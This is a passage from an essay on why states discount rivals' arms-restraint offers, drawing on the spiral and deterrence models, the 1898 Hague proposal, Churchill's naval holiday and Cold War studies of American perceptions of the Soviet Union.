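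Converting the 1986 percentages to standard deviations requires assuming that opinions of the plan followed a bell curve and that people called it fair when their opinion was above some fixed point. The fall from 90% under Reagan's name to 44% under Gorbachev's is then about 1.4 standard deviations. The same method gives about 1.3 for the Stanford divestment booklets, although the university was the opponent in every version of those.

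The effect among Israelis was roughly half as large as in the American studies. An effect of 0.7 standard deviations would have reduced Reagan's 90% to about 72%. One possible reason is that Israelis know their own conflict well and can judge a security plan without relying much on its author's name, whereas few American pedestrians could assess a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. Another is that the Israeli sample was more left-wing, secular and educated than the Jewish population as a whole. The first studies of an effect also often overstate it, especially if they are small.

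Even when the plan was attributed to the Palestinians, its average rating for Israel was 5.09, just above the middle of the scale. The attribution made a mildly attractive plan seem neutral. A shift of that size could decide a close referendum, but it would rarely defeat a proposal that people already had strong reasons to want.

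## The spiral model and the calls to halt the arms race before 1914

The readers in these experiments had only a text to judge. Governments also watch what a rival builds, and often judge its offers by that. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described the spiral model, in which two governments that want only to be safe can each come to believe that the other is planning an attack.

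The spiral starts when a government feels unsafe and buys weapons. Its leaders know that they don't mean to attack anyone and generally assume that this is clear to others, a failing that Butterfield described and Jervis later noted in *Deterrence and Perception*. The rival sees only the new weapons, becomes afraid and buys some of its own. The first government thinks the rival has nothing to fear, so it concludes that the rival must have hostile plans, and it arms again. The rival's leaders reason the same way and take the second round of weapons as proof that they were right to worry.

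In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, said that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical saying that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". A senator agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. On this reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO was strong evidence that the Soviet Union had aggressive intentions.

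Bayes's rule can show how large the mistake is. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that a rival is expansionist, and that an expansionist rival would build up its forces with a probability of 0.9. Suppose also that a security-seeking rival would be frightened enough by American weapons to do the same with a probability of 0.7. News of a build-up should then make the officials only slightly more suspicious:

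P(expansionist, given a build-up) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

But officials who think like Acheson believe that a peaceful rival has no reason to arm. If they put the probability that such a rival would arm at 0.1 instead of 0.7, the same formula gives 90%. Six points of the 40-point increase are reasonable, and the other 34 come from failing to consider that the rival might be afraid.

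### The deterrence model

Jervis compared this with an account in which the danger comes from giving way. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession to an expansionist state and hopes for better behaviour. The expansionist state concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands. When the government finally refuses, the other side doesn't believe it, goes one step too far and sets off a war. A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, points out that both models explain war by misjudgement, but that the misjudgements are opposite ones. The table adds what each model would imply for a restraint proposal:

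| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival is like | Frightened, and content with what it has | Ambitious, and not afraid |
| What goes wrong | Threats make it more hostile | Concessions make it bolder |
| Advice | Conciliate | Stand firm |
| How to treat its call for a halt | Explore the call, because a refusal will look like a wish to attack | Distrust the call, because the rival probably wants time or an advantage |

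A government that follows the wrong advice can do great harm. Many British leaders in the 1930s believed that needless hostility had helped to cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis thought this policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but the Germany they faced was expansionist.

Choosing between the models takes more than asking whether the rival is an aggressor, because some aggressors do not know that they are. A leader who is knowingly probing for weakness will see a concession as weakness. A leader who sincerely thinks his country is the victim may see a concession as justice and firmness as another injury. The handout's example is Kaiser Wilhelm II's Germany, which it says forgot each of its provocations as soon as it had committed them. What the rival asks for also matters, because a concession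 that strengthens the rival, such as territory or industry, may let it take by force what it could not have taken before.

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, objected that the two models leave out an important kind of state that is both frightened and ambitious. Threats make such a state more afraid, and concessions may encourage its ambition, so neither model's advice is safe by itself. Russia in 1898 and Germany in 1912 were arguably both states of this kind.

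### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis's 1978 article asks when one state can make itself safe without endangering another. He gave two conditions. The first is whether it is easier to take territory than to hold it. The second is whether weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. Together they produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
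|---|---|---|
| The weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states are tempted to strike first | States threaten each other, but may all be able to feel safe enough |
| The weapons look different | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may still pay | Doubly stable: aggressors give themselves away and are likely to fail |

Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous of Jervis's four situations. Most leaders expected the next war to be short and thought whoever moved first would win it. But trenches and machine guns had given the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that Europe would have been in the doubly stable situation if its leaders had understood their own weapons, so mistaken beliefs about technology can start a spiral that the technology itself would not cause.

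*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. It finds that they do best when defence has a large advantage and worst somewhere in the middle, where they are better off neither arming lightly nor fighting quickly. This contradicts the view that states become steadily worse off as attack gets easier.

The weapons in the two proposals discussed below could all be used for attack or defence. A field gun can break up an attack or prepare the way for one. Battleships could also serve both purposes, though the British had trouble seeing this. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Grey was right about Berlin, but a navy strong enough to protect British trade could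 also stop German trade and cut off German colonies, as the Germans knew.

*Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* places AI research in the doubly dangerous box, treating capabilities as attack and safety as defence, but describes the analogy as weak in places. If the analogy holds, a government could not easily tell from a rival's research whether the rival was trying to make its systems safer or to get ahead.

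### The Tsar's proposal of 1898

On 24 August 1898 Count Muraviev, the Russian foreign minister, handed the ambassadors in St Petersburg a note on behalf of Tsar Nicholas II. The note proposed an international conference on preserving peace and reducing armaments. Muraviev wrote of "the present intolerable burdens imposed on all nations" by their weapons, as translated in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that the Tsar had "astonished the civilised world".

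The note contained no figures. A second Russian circular, in January 1899, proposed to freeze the size of armies, navies and military budgets for a fixed period, and to ban new kinds of firearms and explosives. When the conference met at The Hague that May, the Russian delegates asked for five years without increases in armies, except for colonial troops, and three years with fixed naval budgets.

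Russia had a pressing reason to want such a freeze. France had just adopted a new kind of field gun, whose barrel slid back on the carriage when fired and then returned to position. The crew no longer had to aim again after every shot, so they could fire many times faster. Replacing thousands of older guns would be extremely expensive. According to the history site 239 Days, many delegates soon suspected that Russia had proposed disarmament because it could not keep up, especially in artillery, while it was expanding in the Far East. Russia had leased Port Arthur, on the Chinese coast, only five months before the Tsar's note.

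Later research largely confirmed the suspicion about money. A history quoted by Econlib says that the finance minister, Count Witte, pushed the Tsar and Muraviev into the proposal for practical reasons. EBSCO, a reference publisher, credits Witte with the idea that a ten-year pause would bring the leading military powers down to Russia's level. According to documents published in the Soviet period, the war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, also played a large part. He had first suggested a private agreement with Austria-Hungary that neither country would buy the new guns.

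A bargain of that kind would have helped Russia against Austria-Hungary, which had yet to re-equip its artillery. It would have helped much less against France or Germany, which had already begun to replace their guns and could have kept what they had. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, objected that Germans were not being crushed by the cost of their army, and that a limit on the number of soldiers would ignore railways, fortresses and training. These were serious objections to the terms, regardless of who had proposed them. On arms, the delegates agreed only that a limit on military spending would be desirable, but they also created a court to settle disputes between states.

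The delegates were therefore right to discount the offer somewhat, but they could infer little about Russia's aims from its poverty. A poor state would want to avoid buying new guns whether it sought only security or planned to conquer its neighbours once it had saved some money, so the offer was not evidence of either aim. Russia's occupation of Port Arthur was much better evidence of its ambition than the Tsar's note.

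The delegates also had less reason to discount the warning that came with the proposal. Istyagin, a Russian historian who worked from newly available archives, stresses the alliance between Russian diplomats and the international peace movement. In campaigning for the proposals, they argued that a world war would be disastrous for everyone who took part. The First World War proved them right, even though Russia had a selfish reason to support the proposals.

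Russia behaved much like the frightened state of the spiral model in Europe and more like the ambitious state of the deterrence model in Asia, so neither model fits it well. After the conference failed to produce a freeze, Russia adopted a quick-firing gun of its own in 1900, and in 1904 its expansion in the Far East led to war with Japan.

### Churchill's naval holiday

Winston Churchill became First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the British navy, in October 1911. On 18 March 1912 he told Parliament that Britain would build two large warships for every one that Germany added to its existing plans. He also proposed a building "holiday", in which Germany would give up the three ships it was due to start in 1913 and Britain would give up five. He repeated the offer in March and October 1913, when it covered two German ships and four British ones. He estimated that the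 holiday would save Germany £6 million and Britain £12 million over three years.

According to figures from Maurer (2014), a historian at the US Naval War College, Britain launched 29 of these ships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany launched 17. That is about 1.71 British ships for every German one. Adding five British and three German ships the next year would have brought the totals to 34 and 20, a ratio of 1.70. A holiday that year would therefore have left the ratio almost unchanged, though Britain's lead would have been 12 ships instead of 14.

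The Germans were right that the plan would keep them in second place, but if Britain meant to go on outbuilding them, they would stay there anyway and pay more for it. Refusing made military sense only if they expected Britain to give up, and they had some reason to. Many members of Churchill's own Liberal Party hated the expense, and David Lloyd George, who ran the Treasury, called the arms race "organised insanity". British critics warned Churchill that repeating a rejected offer would encourage the Germans to think that Britain was tiring. But Britain kept building. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, it entered the war with 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers finished or under construction and Germany with 26, a ratio of 1.73.

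Fear of cheating was a weaker reason to refuse. A shipyard cannot hide a battleship for long, and a country that skipped one year's ships could start building again as soon as it found the other had not stopped. Jervis recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps so that neither side can lose much at any one of them.

#### How the Germans read the offer

The Kaiser sent Churchill a polite message that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, but in private he called the speech arrogant. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also disliked it, although he wanted to spend less on ships and get on better with Britain. According to the British ambassador in Berlin, German leaders could not stop thinking that Churchill had "something up his sleeve".

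By 1914 nothing Churchill did could have reassured some Germans. That March he presented his naval budget without harsh words about the German fleet. The German naval attaché in London reported that Churchill had been polite only because he had noticed that his usual bluntness intimidated no one. When a government interprets a rival's rudeness as hostility and its politeness as cunning, the rival cannot improve its reputation by what it says.

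German politics provides a rough test of whether this was reactive devaluation, as it appears to be. Officials at the German treasury also wanted to limit the navy's spending, and one treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in 1912 rather than accept an increase. The Kaiser consistently sided with the navy secretary, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. The Kaiser resisted a smaller fleet even when Germans asked for it, so he cannot have refused the plan mainly because it came from Churchill. Churchill's name may explain more of the reaction in the German newspapers, almost all of which attacked the plan.

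Tirpitz seems to have understood the offer. He worried in 1913 that the Reichstag, the German parliament, was becoming less hostile to the idea, because taxes were high and many members wanted better relations with Britain. The Social Democrats, who opposed a bigger navy, had become the largest party there in 1912. A holiday might have ended the programme to which Tirpitz had given his career, so he had reason to fear the proposal whether or not Churchill was sincere, and perhaps more reason if Churchill meant it.

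#### What Churchill wanted

Churchill's letters support both a generous and a suspicious reading of his proposal to halt naval building. He told Grey in October 1913 that it was "a profound British interest to procure a halt", and Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador, reported that Churchill meant the plan seriously. Yet Churchill had told a newspaper editor in 1912 that steady building would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". In May 1914 he admitted to Grey and the prime minister that he did not expect the Germans to agree. He still wanted to make the offer, partly because a refusal would help him defend the navy's budget against his own party.

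So Churchill did have an ulterior motive, but he also wanted a halt. A government can gain from an offer whether its rival accepts or refuses, so the offer is weak evidence of good faith. The British ambassador in Berlin thought the Germans disliked the plan because they could not very well accept it and might later be blamed for refusing.

The most useful version of the proposal never reached Tirpitz. Churchill hoped to visit the German naval regatta at Kiel in June 1914 and planned to propose limits on the size of ships, smaller fleets facing each other in home waters, and mutual inspections to reduce spying. These measures would have addressed the fear of a surprise attack, which Churchill had held since the 1911 crisis over Morocco. Grey and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, would not let him go. Grey suggested talks between the naval attachés instead, and war broke out that summer.

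Maurer, writing in a magazine devoted to Churchill's memory, concludes that Germany's rulers should have worked with Churchill. 1914-1918-online holds that the various talks on naval limits could not have succeeded, because neither side would accept an agreement that put it at a disadvantage. Both judgements can be right, since Germany would probably have been better off with a naval holiday even though its rulers did not think so.

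#### Was Germany frightened or ambitious?

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had sought world power and had knowingly risked a great war to get it. Other historians put more weight on the leaders' fear of encirclement by France, Russia and Britain. Glaser points out that Fischer's evidence is not enough to refute the spiral model, though many readers have thought it was. A state may want to expand because it feels unsafe, so a critic would also have to show that insecurity did not drive Germany's interest in war.

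Tirpitz had both motives, since he saw the fleet as protection against a hostile Britain and as a way to make Germany a world power. British policy also gives some support to each model. Firmness may have worked, as the deterrence model predicts, since by the spring of 1914 even Tirpitz thought that more battleships would only help Churchill to keep ahead. But the German navy also led British Liberals, who generally opposed military spending, to support a larger navy of their own, as the spiral model predicts. Churchill made his threat and his offer in the same speech, so we can't tell from the German refusal how Germany would have answered either of them alone.

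### Would rational states spiral?

The main theoretical objection to the spiral model is that two security-seeking states have no reason to fight if each knows that the other is also seeking security. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have argued that such states can often recognize each other, because the weapons a state buys or chooses not to buy reveal something about its aims.

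Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, built a mathematical model of an arms race in which neither state knows whether the other is greedy or how much the other fears it. He found that a build-up should make even an unbiased rival more afraid, as in the calculation above, and that restraint should make the rival less afraid if the restraint is risky enough to put off a greedy state. An aggressor would also make a concession that has no military value, so a persuasive concession has to carry some risk, but not so much that no sensible state would make it.

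Kydd expected weak states, and states for which an arms race would be very costly, to be especially likely to hold back as a signal. Russia in 1898 was such a state, but it asked everyone to stop at the same time instead of stopping first. Churchill's offer was also conditional. Neither proposal was much of a costly signal, because neither government would have given anything up unless its rivals did too.

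In later work Kydd concluded that spirals between security-seeking states are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. If peaceful states can usually identify each other, most remaining rivalries will include at least one state that really is expansionist, so suspicion of a long-standing rival will usually be sound.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, accept much of this for a single encounter but not for a long rivalry. In their basic game, each state either holds back or acts aggressively. A normal state gets 1 if both hold back, 0 if both are aggressive, less than 1 if it exploits the other's restraint, and less than 0 if the other exploits its own. A bad state is always aggressive. Two normal states both prefer peace, but each will choose aggression if it thinks the other is too likely to be bad. Even if each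 is certain that the other is normal, conflict can persist once both expect it, because neither gains by holding back alone.

They then let the game continue over many rounds and allow the states to make mistakes about what they see. They separate three kinds of doubt that writers on spirals often run together:

- *Mistrust* is doubt about the other side's aims or strength.
- *Misperception* is an imperfect view of what the other side has done.
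- *Misunderstanding* is doubt about what the other side has seen, or how much it now trusts you.

Suppose two peaceful states have both held back, but one wrongly thinks it has seen the other arming and arms in response. If both know about the error, the second state can see why the first armed and need not think worse of it. If the second does not know, it sees an unprovoked act, concludes that the first is probably aggressive and arms as well. The first then takes this as confirmation of what it thought it had seen. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that such a conflict can become permanent, and can remain fairly likely even when the chance of a mistake in any one round is tiny, since even a rare mistake is likely to happen eventually in a long rivalry.

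In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its naval programme, because it had learned that German shipyards had received some orders early. The government eventually ordered eight battleships that year, although Churchill, then outside the Admiralty, had argued that four would be enough. The Germans did not finish their ships ahead of schedule. A German official who knew that the programme had not changed could easily have seen the British order as an attempt to crush it.

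This reply shows that rational, peaceful states *can* stay in conflict, but not how often they do. The naval race is not a clear example, because Germany may not have been a peaceful state. The reply still weakens the claim that a long rivalry is itself good evidence that one side is an aggressor. It also suggests a remedy that takes little effort: before a government responds to what it believes it has seen, it can tell its rival, who then has a chance to correct any mistake.

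### Which spirals need a mistake?

Some spirals involve no misperception. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and he divides spirals by cause. In a tragic spiral, a state knows that its weapons will frighten its rival and expects the rival to respond, but sees no other way to be safe. Both sides understand the situation correctly, and neither can escape it. Van Evera prefers to call this a security dilemma and to keep the name "spiral model" for conflicts that depend on misperception.

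One kind of spiral begins when leaders believe that other states usually give in to threats. They threaten a rival, meet resistance, decide that the threat was too mild and make a bigger one. Van Evera counts the Kaiser among these leaders. When the British asked him to limit his fleet, he boasted that they had bitten on granite and that he had perhaps "won their respect", but he had helped to unite the British against him.

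The other begins when leaders fail to see what a rival cares about, often because it does not occur to them that they are the threat. Van Evera's example is the American advance in 1950 towards the Yalu river, on the border between Korea and China. American leaders did not realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping their army away from the river, and China entered the war. The British made a similar but milder mistake when they treated their navy as harmless to Germany.

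Each kind of spiral calls for a different response. Leaders who overestimate the power of threats need to learn how often threats fail, and leaders who cannot see why anyone would fear them need to study how their own country's conduct looks to its rival. In a tragic spiral there is no error to correct, so the two states have to change the situation. Inspections can help, as can giving up weapons mainly useful for attack. Churchill's plan for Kiel included such measures, but his public offers concerned only how many ships each country would build.

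## How Americans judged Soviet restraint, 1953–1985

Historians have to rely on letters and diplomats' reports to learn why German leaders refused Churchill's naval holiday. During the Cold War, American social scientists tried to measure such distrust as it happened. They scored a secretary of state's statements about the Soviet Union, had students rate the actions of both superpowers, and asked senators which outcomes of the arms race each side would prefer.

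### Dulles's image of the Soviet Union

John Foster Dulles was secretary of state under President Dwight Eisenhower from 1953 to 1959 and spoke about the Soviet Union constantly. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, started from the idea that leaders act on their image of a situation, which may differ from the situation itself. He broke Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union into 3,584 assertions and scored each of them on one of four scales:

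| Subject of the assertion | Scale | Number of assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet policy | Friendly to hostile | 2,246 |
| Soviet capabilities | Strong to weak | 732 |
| Soviet success | Satisfied to frustrated | 290 |
| The Soviet Union in general | Good to bad | 316 |

He then tracked the average scores over time to see which ones moved together. Dulles sometimes described Soviet policy as less hostile, mostly in periods when he also described the Soviet Union as weaker or less successful. But his general opinion of the country stayed bad throughout and barely correlated with how hostile he thought its policy was.

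Dulles seems to have taken friendly behaviour as a sign that the Soviets were in trouble. Holsti called this an "inherent bad faith" model. Someone who holds it assumes that the rival is hostile by nature, and so sees a threat as confirmation of hostility and a concession as a sign of weakness or a trick. If Soviet weakness produced the better behaviour, it made sense to answer a concession with more pressure.

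*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* describes the same habit in Dulles's public arguments about disarmament and the Soviet "peace offensive" that followed Stalin's death in 1953. He tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things beyond his control, so he could present almost any event as support for what he already believed.

The missing correlation does not prove that Dulles reasoned badly. He objected to the Soviet Union partly because it was an atheist dictatorship, and a friendly gesture did not change that. He could consistently think that the Soviet government had become less dangerous and was still wicked. Holsti also measured Soviet hostility from Dulles's own statements, so the scores cannot show whether Dulles missed any real improvements in Soviet conduct.

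Dulles's public statements may also have made him look more rigid than he was. He had to persuade Congress to pay for weapons and allies to stay together, and praising Moscow would have helped with neither. In private he told the National Security Council that Soviet behaviour had improved, that the Soviets' ultimate intentions were doubtless still bad, and that the Soviets might eventually become more civilised. He was still separating conduct from character, as the model predicts, but he allowed that the character could change.

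According to American Heritage's *Which Way America?*, Dulles had hoped for cooperation with the Soviet Union after the Second World War. His distrust came largely later, so he had partly learned it from events. Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* finds that he and Eisenhower took until 1956 to alter their perceptions of the Soviet Union, despite the years of change since Stalin's death.

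#### How much should friendly acts have changed his mind?

Suppose Dulles initially saw a 10% chance that the Soviet leaders wanted only security. Suppose also that such leaders would be twice as likely as expansionist ones to make a given friendly gesture. By Bayes's rule, one gesture should raise his estimate to about 18%, so he would be right to remain very suspicious. But four gestures should raise it to 64%, if each is separate evidence.

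The Soviet Union made four conciliatory moves in 1955 and 1956. It signed a treaty that ended the occupation of Austria, gave a naval base back to Finland and announced two large troop cuts. If one cause, such as a shortage of money, lay behind all four, they should count as little more evidence of goodwill than one move would. The Soviet Union also crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and threatened the Western position in Berlin in 1958. An unbiased observer could have ended the decade about as suspicious as he began it, but his suspicion would have risen and fallen along the way.

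### The offers of 1955 and 1956

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed that it, the United States and China should each cut their armed forces to between 1 and 1.5 million men. Western governments had suggested those levels themselves in 1952. The United States did not accept, and in September its delegate told the United Nations that it no longer stood by its earlier disarmament proposals. The United States appears to have rejected its own terms because the Soviet Union had adopted them.

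The rest of the package, however, would have closed military bases on foreign soil, which the Americans needed to defend Western Europe. It also called for pledges from nuclear powers without specifying how they would be checked. The Soviets admitted that a state could make nuclear weapons in secret without inspectors finding out, which made an agreement harder to trust. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of reactive devaluation, even though the West had itself proposed the troop numbers.

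The treaty on Austria is harder to explain away. In January 1955 Dulles held a meeting on arms control. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955) lists an Austrian treaty as one better test of Soviet intentions than disarmament. The Soviet Union signed such a treaty five days after making its disarmament offer, and then withdrew its troops from Austria. Dulles credited Western firmness. He may have been right, since West Germany had just joined NATO and Moscow had reason to limit the damage. But if he would have credited firmness whatever the Soviets intended, the treaty was never a test of their intentions.

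#### The troop cut

In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men within a year. Dulles suggested that the Soviets needed the men as workers. When a reporter asked whether he would prefer that they keep the men in uniform, he said he would "rather have them standing around doing guard duty than making atomic bombs". On that reasoning, the cut did not make the Soviet Union less of a threat, because the discharged men could be put to work on weapons.

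Other Americans were less dismissive. Taiwan Review's *Soviet Arms Maneuver* (1956) quotes a New York Times editorial that called the announcement a "dramatically staged gesture" made for propaganda. The editorial also said the cut would be welcome if the Soviets carried it out and if it helped confirm a move away from Stalin's reliance on force. The Times thus doubted the offer but was willing to treat an actual cut as evidence, which is roughly what an unbiased reader would do.

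Eisenhower offered another explanation at a White House meeting on 23 May, saying that the Soviets were only starting a "new look" like the one his own administration had adopted a couple of years earlier (*Pre-press conference briefings*, 1956). The American new look had saved money by relying more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. Eisenhower was therefore crediting the Soviets with his own government's motive, which is nearly the opposite of assuming bad faith.

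In his public reply, *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1956) welcomed the Soviet reduction and compared it to American cuts since 1945. But he doubted that cuts each government made in its own interest would do much to remove fear.

Some theorists would have given the cut more weight. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their rivals, describes the view that a unilateral arms reduction is credible evidence of a state's intentions because it changes what the state can do in a war. But a cut is credible evidence only if the state gives up real military power. If missiles and bombs could replace the discharged soldiers, Eisenhower was right to be cautious.

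Whatever the motive, the Soviet Union did reduce its forces, so anyone who expected the announcement to be empty was wrong. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later put Soviet forces at about 5.8 million men in 1955 and 3.6 million in 1958.

### The same act by two countries

Evidence about Dulles may not apply to ordinary Americans. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stuart Oskamp began to ask whether they judged the two superpowers by different standards. Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, gave 320 first-year college students a list of 50 actions that both countries had recently taken. The students almost always rated an action favourably when the United States had taken it, and usually rated it unfavourably when the Soviet Union had.

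Oskamp and Hartry also used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. Warlike or hostile actions formed the largest group for both countries, so the students seem to have recognised hostility as the same kind of thing whichever country was responsible. Three smaller groups overlapped very little between the two countries, possibly because the students understood the less warlike acts differently depending on who had done them. For instance, aid to a poor country can look like generosity from one government and bribery from another.

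*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* reports a later study in which American and French-Canadian students answered parallel questionnaires that included some of Oskamp's original statements. Both groups had a double standard. The Canadians were comparing an ally with an adversary, so pride in one's own country cannot be the whole cause.

A double standard for hostile acts can be reasonable. By 1962 each superpower had put missiles close to the other, the Americans in Turkey and the Soviets in Cuba. The missiles in Cuba could hit American cities, whereas those in Turkey were there to protect American allies, so an American who approved only of the missiles in Turkey might have wanted to be safe.

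The same self-interest should have the opposite effect on judgments of restraint. An American who cares only about safety should welcome a Soviet missile cut at least as much as an American one, provided that both are carried out. A lower rating for the Soviet cut would therefore be much better evidence of bias than a lower rating for a Soviet missile base. The overall gap in ratings across 50 actions combines both kinds, so it is a poor measure of how unfairly the students would have judged a Soviet act of restraint.

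### What the senators thought each side wanted

Game theorists often described the nuclear arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) doubted that the superpowers' preferences fit this pattern. He surveyed US senators about the possible outcomes. He could not poll Soviet leaders, so he used stand-ins for them and also reviewed public statements by politicians in both countries.

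He concluded that the race was better described as a perceptual dilemma. Each side liked mutual cuts best, but thought that the other would most like to keep its weapons while its rival disarmed. The table illustrates the idea from the American side with invented values, where a higher number means a better outcome:

| Outcome | Value to the Americans | Value the Americans think it has for the Soviets |
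|---|---|---|
| Both cut | 10 | 6 |
| Only the Soviets cut | 6 | 0 |
| Neither cuts | 2 | 2 |
| Only the Americans cut | 0 | 10 |

If the last column were right, the Soviets would always arm, since 10 is better than 6 and 2 is better than 0. The Americans would then arm too, because arming would be worth 2 to them and being the only side to cut would be worth 0. If the Soviets have the same real values and make the same mistake about the Americans, they will also arm. Each side then gets 2 when both could have had 10, and each takes the other's weapons as proof that it was right.

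Let *q* be the chance that the Soviets will cut arms. Cutting is worth 10*q* to the Americans and arming is worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so cutting is better whenever *q* is above one third. The Americans therefore need only be moderately confident of Soviet restraint to show restraint themselves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they would gain by arming even if they were certain that the Soviets would cut.

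The survey can establish what American senators said they wanted and what they thought Moscow wanted, but the claim that they misjudged Moscow depends on the stand-ins and the speeches. Soviet leaders praised disarmament in public whether or not they meant it. The senators also had an obvious reason to tell a researcher that they preferred mutual cuts to a one-sided advantage.

Some conservatives thought Americans made the opposite mistake. In *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Baroch (1982) warned against assuming that the Soviets were like Americans. The report described the détente of the 1970s, when the superpowers tried to improve relations, as an illusion. On this view, Americans who believed Moscow shared their wish for mutual cuts were projecting. Asking more Americans could not settle this disagreement, because it was about what the Soviet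 leaders wanted.

### Was the distrust warranted?

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, historians could read some of its leaders' private writings. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, used their research to test whether his own best-known idea, the security dilemma, fit the Cold War. If it did, both sides should have been content to keep what they had, and fear of exploitation should have been the main obstacle to a settlement. He largely concluded that the Cold War was not a security dilemma. The historian Francis Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that he was astonished and asked Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not.

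Soviet aims were the main reason. Stalin tried to expand in Iran and Turkey when he saw a chance, and he approved North Korea's invasion of the South because he was convinced that the Americans would not resist. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a Soviet diplomat, privately told an American journalist that Moscow would answer Western concessions with more demands, which is the response the deterrence model predicts. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, which would have made him very hard to reassure.

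Stalin's successors were more interested in stability than he had been, but they did not accept that Communism should stop where it was. When President John F. Kennedy suggested in 1961 that the superpowers should compete without harming each other's vital interests, Khrushchev objected that this would confine Communism to countries that already had it. He saw its spread as a historical process, while the Americans saw Soviet support for revolutions as expansion. For American purposes, it made little difference which view was correct.

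Jervis does not treat the United States as purely innocent. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was in 1945, but they did not believe this was possible, so they tried to reduce Soviet power wherever they could. He calls this a "deep" security dilemma, in which neither side could feel safe while the other remained strong, even if they cleared up their mistrust.

Soviet officials therefore had grounds for suspicion too. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange military blueprints and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Khrushchev told him the idea was impractical and mainly propaganda, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The Americans would have learned more from the exchange, since the Soviet Union was much more secretive. Jervis also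 cites the historian Kenneth Osgood's argument that Eisenhower meant many of his initiatives more to impress Western publics than to reach agreements. A year later American U-2 aircraft began photographing the Soviet Union without permission.

#### What this does to the three findings

Dulles deserves a more favourable judgement than Holsti's study gives him, because much of what he believed about Soviet ambitions was true. Stalin held a similar view of the West. The historian Vladimir Pechatnov, summarising Stalin's letters of 1945, says that Stalin regarded the British and Americans as hidden enemies at worst and rivals at best. Two leaders with such opinions would have had trouble making peace even if each had understood the other's gestures perfectly.

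Dulles could be right about his rival's character and still misjudge the troop cut. Jervis makes an exception for conventional forces in Europe. Researchers have found no serious Soviet plan in the archives for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, but the Soviet army was so large and well positioned for attack that Western governments had to prepare for one. They responded with more nuclear weapons, which threatened the Soviet Union. A smaller Soviet army could have eased Western fears of an invasion even if Moscow kept backing revolutions elsewhere. The 1956 cut was a start, though the remaining army was still set up to attack.

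The students in Oskamp's research also had better reasons for their ratings than the phrase "double standard" suggests. If the Soviet Union was more willing than the United States to change the world at other countries' expense, an arms shipment from Moscow could be more worrying than the same shipment from Washington. This helps to justify rating hostile Soviet acts more harshly. It does much less to justify rating Soviet restraint more harshly, because military cuts by an ambitious state are, if anything, worth more to its rivals than the same cuts by a contented one.

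The idea of a perceptual dilemma holds up best, at least for nuclear weapons. Jervis thinks the arms competition may have been a real security dilemma from the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union became able to strike back after any American attack. Each side tended to believe the other wanted superiority for political leverage, but the evidence suggests both mainly feared falling behind. Plous found something similar when he surveyed the Senate. An American could therefore be right about Soviet ambitions in Africa but wrong about why Moscow was building missiles.

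A shared wish for cuts would still not have guaranteed an agreement. Jervis points out that if each side feels secure only when it has the larger army, agreeing that both should be secure helps very little. A senator and a Soviet official could both prefer mutual cuts to any other outcome and have incompatible cuts in mind. In Jervis's account, mutual security became possible only when leaders on both sides gave up the hope of superiority in return for arrangements that denied it to the other.

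## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

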